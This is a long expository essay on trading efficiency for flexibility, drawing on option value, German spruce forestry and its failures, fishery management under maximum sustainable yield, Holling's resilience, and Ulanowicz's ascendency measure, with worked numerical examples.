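Suppose the owner of a piece of land can build on it now and gain 6. If he waits a year, he will learn whether the land is worth 10 in its natural state, perhaps because it shelters a rare species, or 0. If it is worth 0, he can still build, but the delay cuts his gain to 4. At even odds, waiting is worth

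½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

Preserving the land forever, whatever the owner learned, would be worth only 5. If he compared only the two permanent choices, he would build and gain 6, although he could do better by waiting. Being able to build later adds 2 to the value of leaving the land alone.

Waiting is worse than building now if the owner would learn nothing during the year. He would face the same uncertainty at the end of it, and could then either preserve the land for an expected 5 or build late for 4. If he expects to learn what the land is worth, waiting is better than building now only when the chance that it is worth 10 is more than one in three.

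In 1979 the economist David Kreps applied similar reasoning to menus. Someone who books a restaurant in the morning may not know whether she will want fish or steak that evening. Say the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. At even odds, a restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Kreps proved that anyone whose choices among menus meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes and chose the menu with the best average result across them.

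These methods answer the maximizer's question about flexibility, as long as somebody can fill in the numbers. The landowner knows that the land will be worth 10 or 0, but he cannot include a possibility he has never thought of, such as a use for a plant that no botanist has described. Kreps's diner only needs to act as if she had a list, but a future that has never occurred to her will hardly affect which restaurant she books.

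Bateson's account is more useful here because it focuses on the system's present condition. The dam's operators can see that the first channel is at its limit, that they have 6 ways to divide the rest of the water instead of 11, and that the mill owner is about to expand. They know they will have fewer ways to respond to a drought, a new crop or a burst bank, without having to predict any of these.

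However, the number of options does not show how useful they are. Adding forty dishes a diner dislikes makes a menu longer but no more useful to her. Bateson also did not say how much present benefit people should give up for flexibility, or when they should use it, except for "needed change". His approach works best when the sacrifice is small. If the operators lower the first channel from 12 units to 10, they have 8 ways to divide the remaining water and can supply both sets of crops. If the reduction barely affects the mill, they can make it without knowing which emergency they are preparing for.

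## What happened when forests were managed for timber alone?

In the late eighteenth century, several German states began to manage their forests for a steady income from timber. Over the next two centuries, foresters turned large areas of mixed woodland into even-aged stands of a single conifer, usually spruce or pine. James C. Scott, an American political scientist, opened *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with this history, and it has become a standard warning against managing a living system for one quantity. Some of these forests grew badly, but fewer than Scott suggests. The heaviest recent losses came twenty years after his book.

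### The standard tree

A German prince's officials valued a forest mainly for the money its timber and firewood would bring. Villagers also grazed pigs and cattle there, picked berries, tapped resin and raked up leaves for animal bedding. These uses earned the prince little, so they hardly appeared in the officials' accounts.

The officials needed to know how much wood they had in order to plan their income. Scott, drawing on the historian Henry Lowood, describes how the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted trees. Beckmann's assistants walked side by side through a plot carrying nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right color into every trunk. Each man started with a known number of nails, so they could work out how many trees of each size were in the plot by counting the nails left over.

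Later foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, contained at each size and age. They used these figures to draw up yield tables, which list how much wood a hectare of one species should contain at each age on good, average or poor ground. Here is an invented example.

| Age of stand (years) | Wood per hectare (cubic meters) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 420 | 7.0 |
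| 80 | 640 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 770 | 7.7 |
| 120 | 850 | 7.1 |

A forester who wants the most wood per year should fell these trees at 80 years. If he has 800 hectares, he can divide them into 80 blocks of 10 hectares, each with trees of a different age. Every year he fells and replants the oldest block, which gives him 10 × 640 = 6,400 cubic meters a year as long as the trees grow as the table predicts.

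If he wants the most money, he may fell them sooner. At 3 percent interest and constant prices, the money from selling 420 cubic meters at age 60 would grow in twenty years to the price of 759 cubic meters, but the trees would have grown only to 640. German foresters argued over this calculation for much of the nineteenth century, and Saxony became known for using it to manage its state forests.

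The tables were accurate only for evenly spaced stands of a single species and age, so foresters cleared the undergrowth, felled the old forest block by block and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine in rows. Spruce grew fast and straight and sold well, and Germans called it the *Brotbaum*, or bread tree.

This system maximized timber only within a limit. The Saxon mining official Hans Carl von Carlowitz had argued in 1713 that people should fell no more wood than grows back, and the division into blocks enforced such a limit. In Bateson's terms, the foresters held the yearly harvest steady by changing almost everything else in the forest.

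### Legibility

Scott calls what the foresters wanted "legibility". A forest, town or population is legible if an official who has never been there can identify, count and compare what it contains. Scott saw the same aim behind permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, all of which helped states tax and conscript people.

Scott accepted that every map or table leaves things out, but he objected to the foresters making the real forest simpler until it matched their simplified description. A new spruce forest was easy to inspect, and workers with little training could fell and replant it. But the old forest had contained insects, fungi, birds and many kinds of plants that no table listed, and some of them had helped the trees grow.

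In Scott's account, the first crop of spruce did very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Problems appeared in the second crop, often about a century after the first planting. Spruce needles decay slowly and make the soil more acidic, so the trees got nutrients back less quickly. Trees of one species and one age gave pests plenty of food and were more likely to blow over together in a storm. Foresters tried to replace what they had removed by putting up nest boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

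Many private owners with a few hectares and plenty of local knowledge also planted spruce, because it paid. The Austrian economists' argument that central planners lack the local knowledge they need therefore does not explain the spruce very well. Scott reached much the same conclusions as the Austrians, as the economist DeLong pointed out in a 1999 review of his book. Legibility may explain how a state managed so many forests in the same way, but anyone who wanted only timber had a reason to choose spruce.

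### Did the second crop fail?

Scott's main figure for the decline is a 20 to 30 percent loss of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. He took it from *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a booklet that the Bavarian forester Richard Plochmann wrote for Oregon State University. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann presents it as common knowledge that spruce stands had often dropped one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for how well trees grow on a piece of ground.

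The best-known measurements behind this belief come from Saxony in the 1920s, where the forester Eilhard Wiedemann found second and third crops of spruce growing poorly. Evans reports in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* that 8 percent of the plantations had dropped two quality classes. If each of these lost 30 percent of its growth and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 2.4 percent. The real average may have been higher, since other plantations may also have declined, though less severely. But a loss of 20 to 30 percent was probably not typical of spruce plantations.

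Evans attributes most of the decline to planting spruce on unsuitable ground. Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, explains that on poorly drained clay, the roots of the old broadleaved trees had left channels that drained the soil. After spruce replaced those trees, the channels gradually plugged. The waterlogged soil kept the spruce roots shallow in wet seasons, and in dry summers they could not reach water. On better-drained ground, the problem appeared only where earlier use had damaged the soil.

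Some of that earlier damage came from the villagers. For decades they raked up leaves for bedding, which removed nutrients that would otherwise have gone back to the soil. Scott was right that scientific forestry ignored the villagers' needs, but raking, one of the customs it tried to restrict, was bad for the trees.

Powers also cites a 1975 review by Earl Stone, who found that many reported declines had not happened. Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second crop had usually grown faster than the first. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes* adds that European forests now generally grow faster than they did fifty years earlier.

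But faster growth does not prove that the soil is healthy. The forest scientists Pretzsch and del Río attribute the changes in growth to a changing climate and to substances deposited from the air, not to anything foresters did. Nitrogen from the air acts as a fertilizer and could hide a loss of soil fertility. Evans, who spent his career in plantation forestry, raises this possibility himself.

Scott also wrote that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered the German language to describe the worst cases. But *Beschädigte Vegetation und sterbender Wald* (Bemmann, 2012) traces the idea through a long German debate about air pollution, and trees damaged by industrial smoke are not evidence against planting a single species.

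Evans compares later crops in other countries too.

| Plantation | Change in later crops | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30 percent lower | Burning of debris, then weeds |
| Patula pine, Swaziland | Third crop 11 percent higher than second on most soils | Debris left on the ground |
| Chinese fir, southern China | Second crop about 10 percent lower, third up to 40 percent lower again | Burning and removal of all organic matter |

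The Swaziland figures come from 38 plots that Evans followed for decades. Nobody fertilized them, and the third crop grew through a severe drought, although some of its trees probably came from better seed. In South Australia, foresters stopped burning the debris, controlled the weeds and planted improved stock, and later crops now grow better than the first. A single species can therefore produce well for at least three crops if it suits the ground and foresters leave enough organic matter behind. Much of the decline came from practices that foresters could change, although Scott's account makes it seem like an unavoidable result of simplifying the forest.

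### Was there a wood shortage?

The reformers thought they were preventing a disaster. Powers describes much of Europe as facing a wood crisis by the eighteenth century, after centuries of clearing land for farms and burning charcoal to make iron. By 1789, trees covered only 14 percent of France. Planting conifers was already an old response, since the city of Nuremberg had seeded several hundred hectares of burned land with pine, spruce and fir in 1368.

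The historian Joachim Radkau has argued since the 1980s that officials often exaggerated the shortage to justify taking control of forests from villagers. The shortage probably varied widely from place to place, because wood was expensive to move except by river. A town could run short of fuel while trees rotted in a valley two days away.

Scott's version also makes the foresters look more uniform than they were. Georg Ludwig Hartig, one of the founders of scientific forestry, was known for regrowing beech from the seed of old trees that he left standing. His contemporary Wilhelm Pfeil distrusted general rules and told foresters to ask the trees how they grew. In 1886 Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, published a book in favor of mixed forests. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022) describes how foresters in parts of Germany put groups of beech back into spruce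 stands about a century ago to protect the soil. Some German foresters noticed the damage and tried to correct it, but correction was slow because the results of a forester's choice could take a hundred years to appear.

The reform did produce wood. Evans estimates that plantations worldwide typically grow two to four times as much timber per year as natural forest. Riedel (2024) reports in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* that Germany now has about 3.7 billion cubic meters of wood in its forests, more than any other country in the European Union. A country that had kept all its old mixed woodland might have had to import more timber or fell more of its forest each year.

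### Drought and beetles since 2018

Norway spruce grows naturally in cool, wet mountains and in northern Europe, but German foresters had planted it far beyond those places, including in warm lowlands. Central Europe had hot, dry summers from 2018 to 2020, and bark beetles spread through the weakened trees.

The female beetle lays her eggs under the bark, where the larvae eat the tissue that carries sugar down to the roots. A healthy spruce can drown a few beetles in resin. A tree short of water produces less resin, and enough beetles attacking at once can kill even a healthy tree. Suppose each infested tree produces enough beetles to kill three more. If the beetles breed twice in a summer, the second generation kills 9 trees. A longer, warmer summer may allow a third generation, which kills 27. This is a runaway of the kind Bateson described, and only cold weather, natural enemies or a shortage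 of spruce slows it.

Inventory teams measured more than 520,000 trees across Germany for the 2022 survey. Riedel reports that the volume of living spruce had fallen by 220 million cubic meters, or 18.2 percent, since 2017. Spruce covered 460,000 fewer hectares than in 2012, and pine had replaced it as the most common tree. According to Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, the spruce losses were the main reason the country's forests released more carbon dioxide than they absorbed between 2017 and 2022. Deciduous stands still absorbed more than they released.

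These losses show that relying heavily on spruce was dangerous, but they do not show how much of the danger came from growing it in pure stands. Pine forests are the least mixed in Germany, with 61 percent of their area counted as mixed, compared with 75 percent for spruce forests. Yet the volume of pine rose by 23.6 million cubic meters between 2012 and 2022. Pine tolerates dry ground much better than spruce, so the choice of species and site may have mattered more than whether the stand was mixed. "Mixed" is also a loose label, since a stand qualifies if a second genus of tree covers a tenth of its area.

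Broadleaved trees were also damaged. Riedel says that the inventory barely captures the recent drought damage to beech, and that beetles are killing oaks in some regions. According to Clean Energy Wire, 36 percent of the trees in a later government survey of tree crowns had lost a significant share of their foliage. The volume of ash fell by about 12 million cubic meters between 2012 and 2022, largely because of a fungal disease. Ash usually grows among other species, which did not save the ash trees but usually left other trees standing around them.

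### What does mixing species do?

Mixing species limits the loss in any one place. If beetles kill 80 percent of the spruce, a pure spruce stand loses 80 percent of its trees, while a stand that is half spruce and half beech loses 40 percent. But an owner with one hectare of pure spruce and one of pure beech also loses 40 percent of the trees overall. Two mixed hectares do better than that only if mixing also brings another benefit, such as fewer attacks on each spruce or surviving beeches that grow into the gaps.

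Hervé Jactel and Eckehard Brockerhoff pooled 119 studies in 2007 and found that insects damaged trees less in more diverse forests. The effect was most consistent for insects that feed on only a few related tree species, such as the spruce bark beetle. Insects with broader diets sometimes did as much damage in mixed forests, or more.

Growing tree species together protects some of them against drought more than others. In 2013, Hans Pretzsch and two colleagues used the growth rings of 559 spruce, beech and oak trees in southern Germany to compare how they coped with the droughts of 1976 and 2003. Beech resisted and recovered better in mixed stands than in pure ones, while spruce and oak did about equally well in both.

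Mixed stands can also produce more wood. Pretzsch and colleagues found in 2015 that mountain forests of spruce, fir and beech yielded about 20 percent more than neighboring pure stands. The result depends on which pure stand the mixture is compared with. Suppose pure spruce grows 14 cubic meters per hectare a year and pure beech grows 8. A half-and-half mixture that grows 12.5 beats their average of 11, but an owner who wants only volume would still choose spruce. Similarly, in a large planting experiment in China, plots with sixteen species had stored more than twice as much carbon after eight years as the average single-species plot, but only about as much as pure plots of either of two commercial species.

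Plochmann did not think mixing species was always right. In *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), he said that German foresters had planted Douglas fir, an American tree, in small groups among native trees because they feared an unknown disease might wipe it out. The firs outgrew their neighbors, stood above them "like little towers or chimneys", and blew down in storms. Plochmann concluded that Douglas fir should grow in large pure stands, as it does in America after fires, but he wanted Japanese larch to grow with beech, which would shade the soil.

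Powers defends plantations more broadly, arguing that they resist disturbance less than old natural forests but recover faster, because their nutrients circulate quickly and young trees soon spread into gaps. This argument applies when some of the trees survive, but less so after beetles have killed a whole hillside and the owner has to replant or wait for seed.

### Omitted goods and lost choices

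In the German case, the foresters' model left out two kinds of things, and the two omissions call for different remedies. It left out goods that mattered in their own right, such as grazing and berries, which the villagers lost even where the spruce grew perfectly. As in the garden planted only with vegetables, the forester had no reason to keep goods that his objective ignored. The model also left out things the timber itself depended on, such as the channels that drained the clay. A forester who understood the drainage could have kept broadleaved trees on the clay and planted spruce elsewhere while still aiming only for timber.

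A pure stand also gives its owner fewer ways to respond when conditions change. A forester who planted spruce on a warm, low hillside in 1950 might have had a yield table that was exactly right for the soil and climate of his time. The spruce would have grown as the table predicted for nearly seventy years, until the climate changed and beetles killed the stand. If he had mixed in beech and fir, whoever managed the forest in 2018 could have cleared the dead spruce and kept the rest.

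Scott's evidence mostly concerns what the foresters' model left out. The second crops on Saxon clay grew poorly because the trees were unsuited to the ground, which a better model could have included. The losses since 2018 are stronger evidence for Bateson's claim about flexibility, because they followed a shock to stands that had often grown well. But a fair test would compare pure and mixed spruce stands of the same age on the same kind of ground, and the national totals do not.

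The people who buy the wood have lost choices too. Riedel notes that German sawmills mostly process conifer logs between 20 and 40 centimeters thick, while more and more of the country's wood is in thicker trees. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports a forecast that spruce will remain plentiful until 2035 and that stocks and supply will have halved by 2050. The sawmills are much like the mill owner who built for the full flow of one channel. They can install new machines or learn to sell beech, but both cost money, and a forest replanted today will not supply them for decades.

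## What happened when fisheries were managed for maximum yield?

After the Second World War, fishery managers began to aim for the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a fish stock (a population managed as one unit) can replace year after year. The German foresters had a similar aim for timber, but a fish stock can collapse, and sometimes recover, within one manager's career. Fisheries therefore give more chances to see whether a system held at its most productive point can survive a shock.

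### The largest catch that lasts

Biologists usually derive the MSY from the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838. A stock of *N* tons grows each year by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

Here *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the waters can support. A small stock adds little because it has few parents, and a stock near *K* adds little because the fish run short of food and space. Rearranging the formula shows where growth is greatest:

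*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *rK*/4 − (*r*/*K*)(*N* − *K*/2)².

The squared term can only reduce growth, and it is zero when *N* = *K*/2. Growth is therefore greatest at half the carrying capacity, where the stock adds *rK*/4 a year. Fishers can take that amount each year without shrinking the stock.

Suppose that *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 1,000 tons. The MSY is 100 tons a year, with 500 tons left in the water. Managers set a fixed quota of 100 tons, and then a bad year cuts the stock to 450. It now grows by 0.4 × 450 × 0.55 = 99 tons, but fishers still take 100, so it falls to 449. This is another of Bateson's runaways, because a smaller stock grows less and the gap between growth and catch widens every year.

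Managers could instead let fishers take a fifth of the current stock. At 500 tons, this also gives a catch of 100 tons. At 450 tons, it gives only 90, which is 9 tons less than the stock's growth, so the stock recovers.

| Years after the bad year | Stock with a quota of 100 tons | Stock if fishers take a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 438 | 494 |
| 20 | 418 | 499 |
| 30 | 380 | 500 |
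| 40 | 282 | 500 |
| 47 | 18 | 500 |

With the quota, fishers land exactly 100 tons a year for 47 years and then have almost nothing left to catch. Anyone who looked only at the landings during those years would have thought the fishery was steady. Taking a fifth of the stock each year instead makes the landings vary but keeps the stock safe. If fishers take a fraction *h* of the stock each year, the stock settles at *K*(1 − *h*/*r*), or dies out if *h* is as large as *r*.

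### Larkin's epitaph

Diplomats used the idea of maximum sustainable yield before biologists had a theory for it. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, trace the first version to a bell-shaped curve that W. M. Chapman published in a US State Department magazine in 1949. One side of the curve represented "inadequate" fishing, such as fishing for the Latin American tuna that the US fleet wanted to catch. The other side represented "excessive" fishing, such as fishing for the Alaska salmon that Japan wanted. Chapman didn't explain the curve's shape. The American biologist M. B. Schaefer provided an explanation in 1954 with the logistic model.

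In 1977 the Canadian fishery biologist Peter Larkin published "An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield." He argued that fishing at the maximum sustained yield leaves few old fish, so a stock comes to depend on one or two young age groups and may collapse if they fail to breed. He also pointed out that nobody can take the maximum from a predator and its prey at once, and that the largest catch is seldom the most profitable.

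Larkin also raised the problem of mixed stocks. Suppose the same nets catch two runs of salmon, one with an *r* of 0.4 and the other 0.15. Taking a fifth of the fish is ideal for the productive run but wipes out the slower one, because 0.2 is more than its *r*. The total catch may hardly show the loss.

Some advisers had already moved away from fixed catches. In *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, Gulland and Boerema found the simple idea of a sustainable yield inadequate for complex biological systems. One of their alternatives was to calculate the catch from a desired harvest rate, as in the rule of taking a fifth.

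### The collapse of northern cod

Fishers had caught cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly five centuries, usually less than 300,000 metric tons a year. Foreign factory trawlers joined them in the 1960s, and the catch of this stock, called northern cod, reached about 800,000 tons in 1968. Ten years later it was below 150,000 tons. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and its managers chose a target more cautious than the maximum sustainable yield, planning to take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year. They expected the cod to recover.

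Catches rose above 250,000 tons in the late 1980s, but scientists had badly overestimated the stock. They had relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates, which can stay high as cod become scarce because crews keep finding the remaining dense schools. In 1989 the scientists corrected their estimates and advised a quota of about 125,000 tons. The government feared layoffs in the fish plants and set the 1990 quota near 200,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. By the mid-1990s the spawning stock was roughly 1 percent of its size in the early 1960s.

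Biologists still disagree about how much of the cod collapse was due to fishing. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone explained it. Others pointed to unusually cold water in the early 1990s and to a crash in capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Seals may have slowed the recovery. These causes could have acted together, since a stock already reduced by fishing is less able to survive several bad years. Canada reopened a small commercial fishery in 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tons.

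The managers of northern cod had a safer rule than MSY but applied it to a wrong number, though the case is often described as a failure of MSY. If managers believe the example stock is twice its real size, taking a fifth of their estimate removes two fifths of the fish. Because *r* is also 0.4, the stock then shrinks toward zero. A proportional rule therefore protects a stock only if managers can estimate its size accurately. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) add in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that managers have strong short-term reasons to accept the most optimistic estimate, and that this bias contributed to past collapses.

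Once people had invested in fish plants, as the mill owner had in his bigger mill, managers found it hard to reduce the catch even when they knew it was too large.

### Steadiness and resilience

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling had described this kind of danger in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He distinguished two properties that people tended to confuse. He called a system stable if it fluctuates little and returns quickly to its resting point after a disturbance, and resilient if it can absorb large disturbances and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

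Holling described a resilient system as having a wide "domain of attraction", the range of states from which it returns to its usual behavior. If a disturbance pushes the system out of this range, it moves toward a different state or extinction. The example stock's domain has an edge whenever the quota is below the MSY.

| Fixed quota (tons a year) | Stock settles at | Stock collapses if it falls below | Margin of safety |
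|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 750 | 250 | 500 |
| 84 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 96 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Raising the quota from 75 to 84 tons reduces the safety margin by 100 tons. Raising it from 96 to 100 adds less than half as much fish but reduces the margin by 200 tons. In this case, Bateson's claim about flexibility follows from the arithmetic, because the last few tons of quota use up all the remaining room to adjust.

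Holling's main evidence came from the Great Lakes. Fishers on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The collapse was apparently triggered by the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Lampreys were still scarce at the time, but fishers were probably already taking the maximum that the trout could replace, so a small number of extra deaths may have been enough to cause the collapse.

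Holling concluded that fishing had left the trout vulnerable to collapse, and that without the lamprey "it would have been something else". He could not show this, because he had no similar lake with lampreys but little fishing to compare. In Lake Superior, trout later recovered after managers poisoned lamprey larvae, restocked the lake and restricted fishing. Because they did all three, the recovery doesn't show which cause mattered most.

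Other stocks failed to recover after fishing eased, as Holling's picture of separate domains predicts. Lake Erie's herring collapsed in the early 1920s, before the lake's water had seriously deteriorated, and stayed scarce. In Windermere, an English lake, experimental trapping sharply reduced the number of perch within three years. Trapping in the lake's northern basin ended in 1947, but the perch had not returned to their old level when Holling wrote. He admitted that his sample was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully.

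He also thought that stability and resilience often work against each other. Thirty years of records on Canadian forest insects showed that populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but could absorb extreme weather, while those in mild climates were steadier but more vulnerable. In the example stock, stability and resilience decline together. As the quota approaches 100 tons, the stock loses its margin and returns to its resting point more slowly, even though the catch stays steady.

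### Fires, budworms and command and control

Holling later extended his warning from fish to nearly everything people manage. In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), he and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe described a "pathology" in which an agency suppresses the natural variation in one quantity, such as fires or insect numbers, and succeeds for a while. People invest on the assumption that the success will last, while the ecosystem becomes less able to absorb a shock. Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical kinds and ranges of natural variation.

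Fire suppression in the American West is the best-known example. Many dry ponderosa pine forests used to burn lightly every decade or two, which killed small trees and cleared fallen needles and branches. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted the goal of controlling every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Small trees and dead wood accumulated, and a fire that escaped could climb into the crowns and kill the old pines too. Hotter, drier weather has also made fires worse. Suppression has probably changed much less in high, cool forests that naturally burn only once in a century or more.

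Spruce budworms are caterpillars that eat the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s, separated by long periods when the insect was very rare. An outbreak kills much of the mature balsam fir and lets spruce and birch grow in its place. Young fir then comes back. The numbers of insects and trees swing violently, but Holling thought these swings allowed the whole community to persist.

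The province of New Brunswick began spraying its forests with insecticide in the 1950s. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling says this saved the pulp and paper industry in the short term and encouraged it to build more mills. The spraying also left a moderate infestation spread over larger areas of similar, partly eaten trees. Pesticide costs rose with the price of oil, and in the late 1970s an inventory showed too little wood to supply the existing mills. The province then rewrote its forest laws.

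Not spraying for budworm could be worse for anyone who needed the trees. Nova Scotia chose not to spray Cape Breton Island in the 1970s and lost most of the mature fir there. Holling's account of the insect is also in dispute. The entomologist Tomo Royama argued in 1984 that budworm numbers follow a slow cycle, driven largely by parasites and disease, rather than jumping between a low level and a high one. If he is right, spraying may have contributed less to the next outbreak than Holling thought.

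The grasslands of eastern and southern Africa show the mechanism more clearly. Wild herds used to graze them intensely and then move on. Heavy grazing favored deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the rest periods favored grasses that grow faster but dry out easily. Ranchers replaced the herds with a moderate number of cattle that grazed all year. The fast-growing grasses then crowded out the deep-rooted ones, and the land became more productive until a drought came. Woody shrubs could then take over, and the grass might not return even if the ranchers removed their cattle.

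This closely matches Bateson's point about the quiet street that fills with parked cars. When grazing stopped varying, fast-growing grasses took the space that drought-resistant ones would have needed.

Holling compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive, and found about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals. He concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" makes the regulated part of a system less resilient. Three groups that differ in many other ways cannot establish a law like that. Birds and mammals also seem to contradict it, because they keep their temperature very steady and thrive. Holling gave a good reason why they survive. They have five overlapping ways to control their temperature, including sweating or panting and burning more food, and each works under somewhat different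 conditions, whereas New Brunswick relied mainly on spraying.

### Does smoothing the short term bring on collapse?

Simulations can isolate the effect of reducing variation because they can hold everything else constant. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) simulated a lake, a fish stock and a cattle range, each of which can shift abruptly from a state people want to one they don't. In each model, a manager tried to reduce the ups and downs over a few years.

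The model was of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. In it, the lake stays clear as long as less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square meter enter it each year. Above 1.84 grams, algae make it permanently murky. A sewage plant could counteract recent shocks by releasing slightly more or less phosphorus. These adjustments reduced variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer periods, and the lake turned murky at a lower average phosphorus load.

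The fish stock also collapsed at a lower fishing intensity when the manager adjusted the catch to keep it steady. A small rise in the average catch caused part of the harm, but the stock still collapsed at a lower intensity when the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks and left the fishing rule alone. On the cattle range, when the manager controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady, it took fewer cattle to make the grass disappear.

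Engineers call a similar effect in linear control systems Bode's law. A controller that reduces variation at some frequencies increases it at others, much as a waterbed rises in one place when pressed in another. Carpenter and colleagues note that no equally complete theory exists for ecosystems, which are not linear.

Slow swings in conditions are more dangerous than fast ones because bad years come in a row. Suppose the example stock has a quota of 96 tons, so that it holds steady at 600 tons and collapses below 400. A bad year kills an extra 60 tons, and a good year adds 60. If good and bad years alternate, the stock stays above 500 tons. But four bad years in a row reduce it to about 369 tons, and it will not recover in ordinary years.

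Bateson would have welcomed the conclusion, but these models don't contain his mechanism, in which other variables move into the range that one variable leaves unused. In the models, the manager exchanges many small swings for fewer long ones, which are more likely to cross a threshold. Carpenter and colleagues come closer to Bateson when they draw on other research to suggest that systems without disturbance become slow to adapt, and that moderate stress can make them hardier. They also observe that fluctuations often grow as an ecosystem nears a threshold, so a manager who suppresses them may lose an early warning.

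The results come from a small group of related models. Letting the catch vary more also puts fishing towns at risk, since a town may not survive three poor seasons even if accepting them would protect the stock for a century. Managers can more easily let the catch vary where towns can save or insure themselves against bad years.

### Recoveries, and targets that became limits

Many fisheries have done better since managers began to control them more strictly. Ray Hilborn, a fishery scientist at the University of Washington, led a 2020 study of stocks that supply nearly half the world's catch and found that they were growing on average. He called the idea that fish stocks are declining around the world and management is failing "totally wrong", according to UW News' *Fisheries management is actually working, global analysis shows*. In *Global status of groundfish stocks*, Hilborn, Hively and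 colleagues found the same for 349 stocks of fish that live near the sea floor, such as cod. Their average abundance was above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

An average can hide depleted stocks. One stock at 160 percent of its target size and another at 50 percent average 105 percent. Britten and colleagues calculated the global average in ten plausible ways, and four showed no full recovery. Up to 48 percent of individual stocks were still below their target size in 2016, down from a peak of 57 percent in 2007. The share fished too hard had fallen further, from 59 percent in 1989 to 40 percent.

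Stocks that scientists assess also tend to be better managed than the rest. The 2025 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which covers more of the other stocks, classed 35.5 percent of 2,570 stocks as overfished, up from about 10 percent in 1974. In the Northeast Pacific, where management is strict, about 93 percent of stocks were at sustainable levels, compared with 35 percent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. These regions differ in more than management, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that controlling a fishery usually ruins it.

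Managers have also changed how they use the MSY. Pauly and Froese write that most fishery scientists, and the relevant laws, now treat it as a limit that fishing should stay below. Even if managers aimed exactly at the MSY and succeeded, the stock would be too small about half the time. *The journey to set targets and limits in fisheries management*, from ICES, the body that advises North Atlantic governments on fishing, suggests that limits may be more powerful than targets, especially when laws support them.

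Pauly and Froese recommend rebuilding commercial stocks to around 60 percent of their unfished size. In the example, that means keeping 600 tons in the water and taking 16 percent of that each year. The catch is 96 tons, only 4 percent below the maximum, and takes about a fifth less effort.

A manager who maximized profit would also keep more than 500 tons in the water, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. So some of the benefit comes from a better objective, as Bateson's critics would expect. But unlike a fixed limit on how far the stock may fall, the most profitable stock in this model moves back toward 500 tons as fishing gets cheaper, which leaves less margin for a bad year.

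## Can the trade-off between efficiency and spare capacity be measured?

The margin of safety is easy to see in the model fish stock, because the stock is a single number with a simple growth formula. In a food web or an economy, the spare capacity is spread over many connections, and nobody has a formula for the whole. Robert Ulanowicz, an American ecologist trained as a chemical engineer, has tried since about 1980 to measure this spare capacity using only the flows along those connections.

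### Ascendency and overhead

Ulanowicz calculates three quantities from a list of flows, such as the carbon that each species in a wetland takes from the others. Ascendency, *A*, measures how tightly the flows are channelled. Overhead, Φ, measures how widely they are spread over parallel pathways. Capacity, *C*, is the sum of the two.

Let *T*ᵢⱼ be the flow from *i* to *j*, *Out*ᵢ everything that leaves *i*, *In*ⱼ everything that reaches *j*, and *T* the total of all flows. Then

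*A* = Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log₂(*T*ᵢⱼ × *T* / (*Out*ᵢ × *In*ⱼ))

Φ = −Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log₂(*T*ᵢⱼ² / (*Out*ᵢ × *In*ⱼ))

*C* = *A* + Φ = −Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log₂(*T*ᵢⱼ / *T*).

The ratio *a* = *A*/*C* runs from 0 to 1, and Ulanowicz calls it the degree of order.

The formula for ascendency compares each flow with the flow there would be if all the sources divided their output among the users in the same proportions. Suppose two sources send out 50 units each and two users receive 50 each, for a total of 100. With an even split, each of the four flows would be 25. Say the actual flows are 40, 10, 10 and 40. The large ones are 1.6 times the even split, and log₂ 1.6 is 0.678. The small ones are 0.4 times the even split, and log₂ 0.4 is −1.322. Ascendency is therefore

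80 × 0.678 − 20 × 1.322 = 27.8.

Capacity is 80 × log₂(100/40) + 20 × log₂(100/10) = 172.2, so *a* is 0.16.

| Flows | Ascendency | Overhead | Capacity | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
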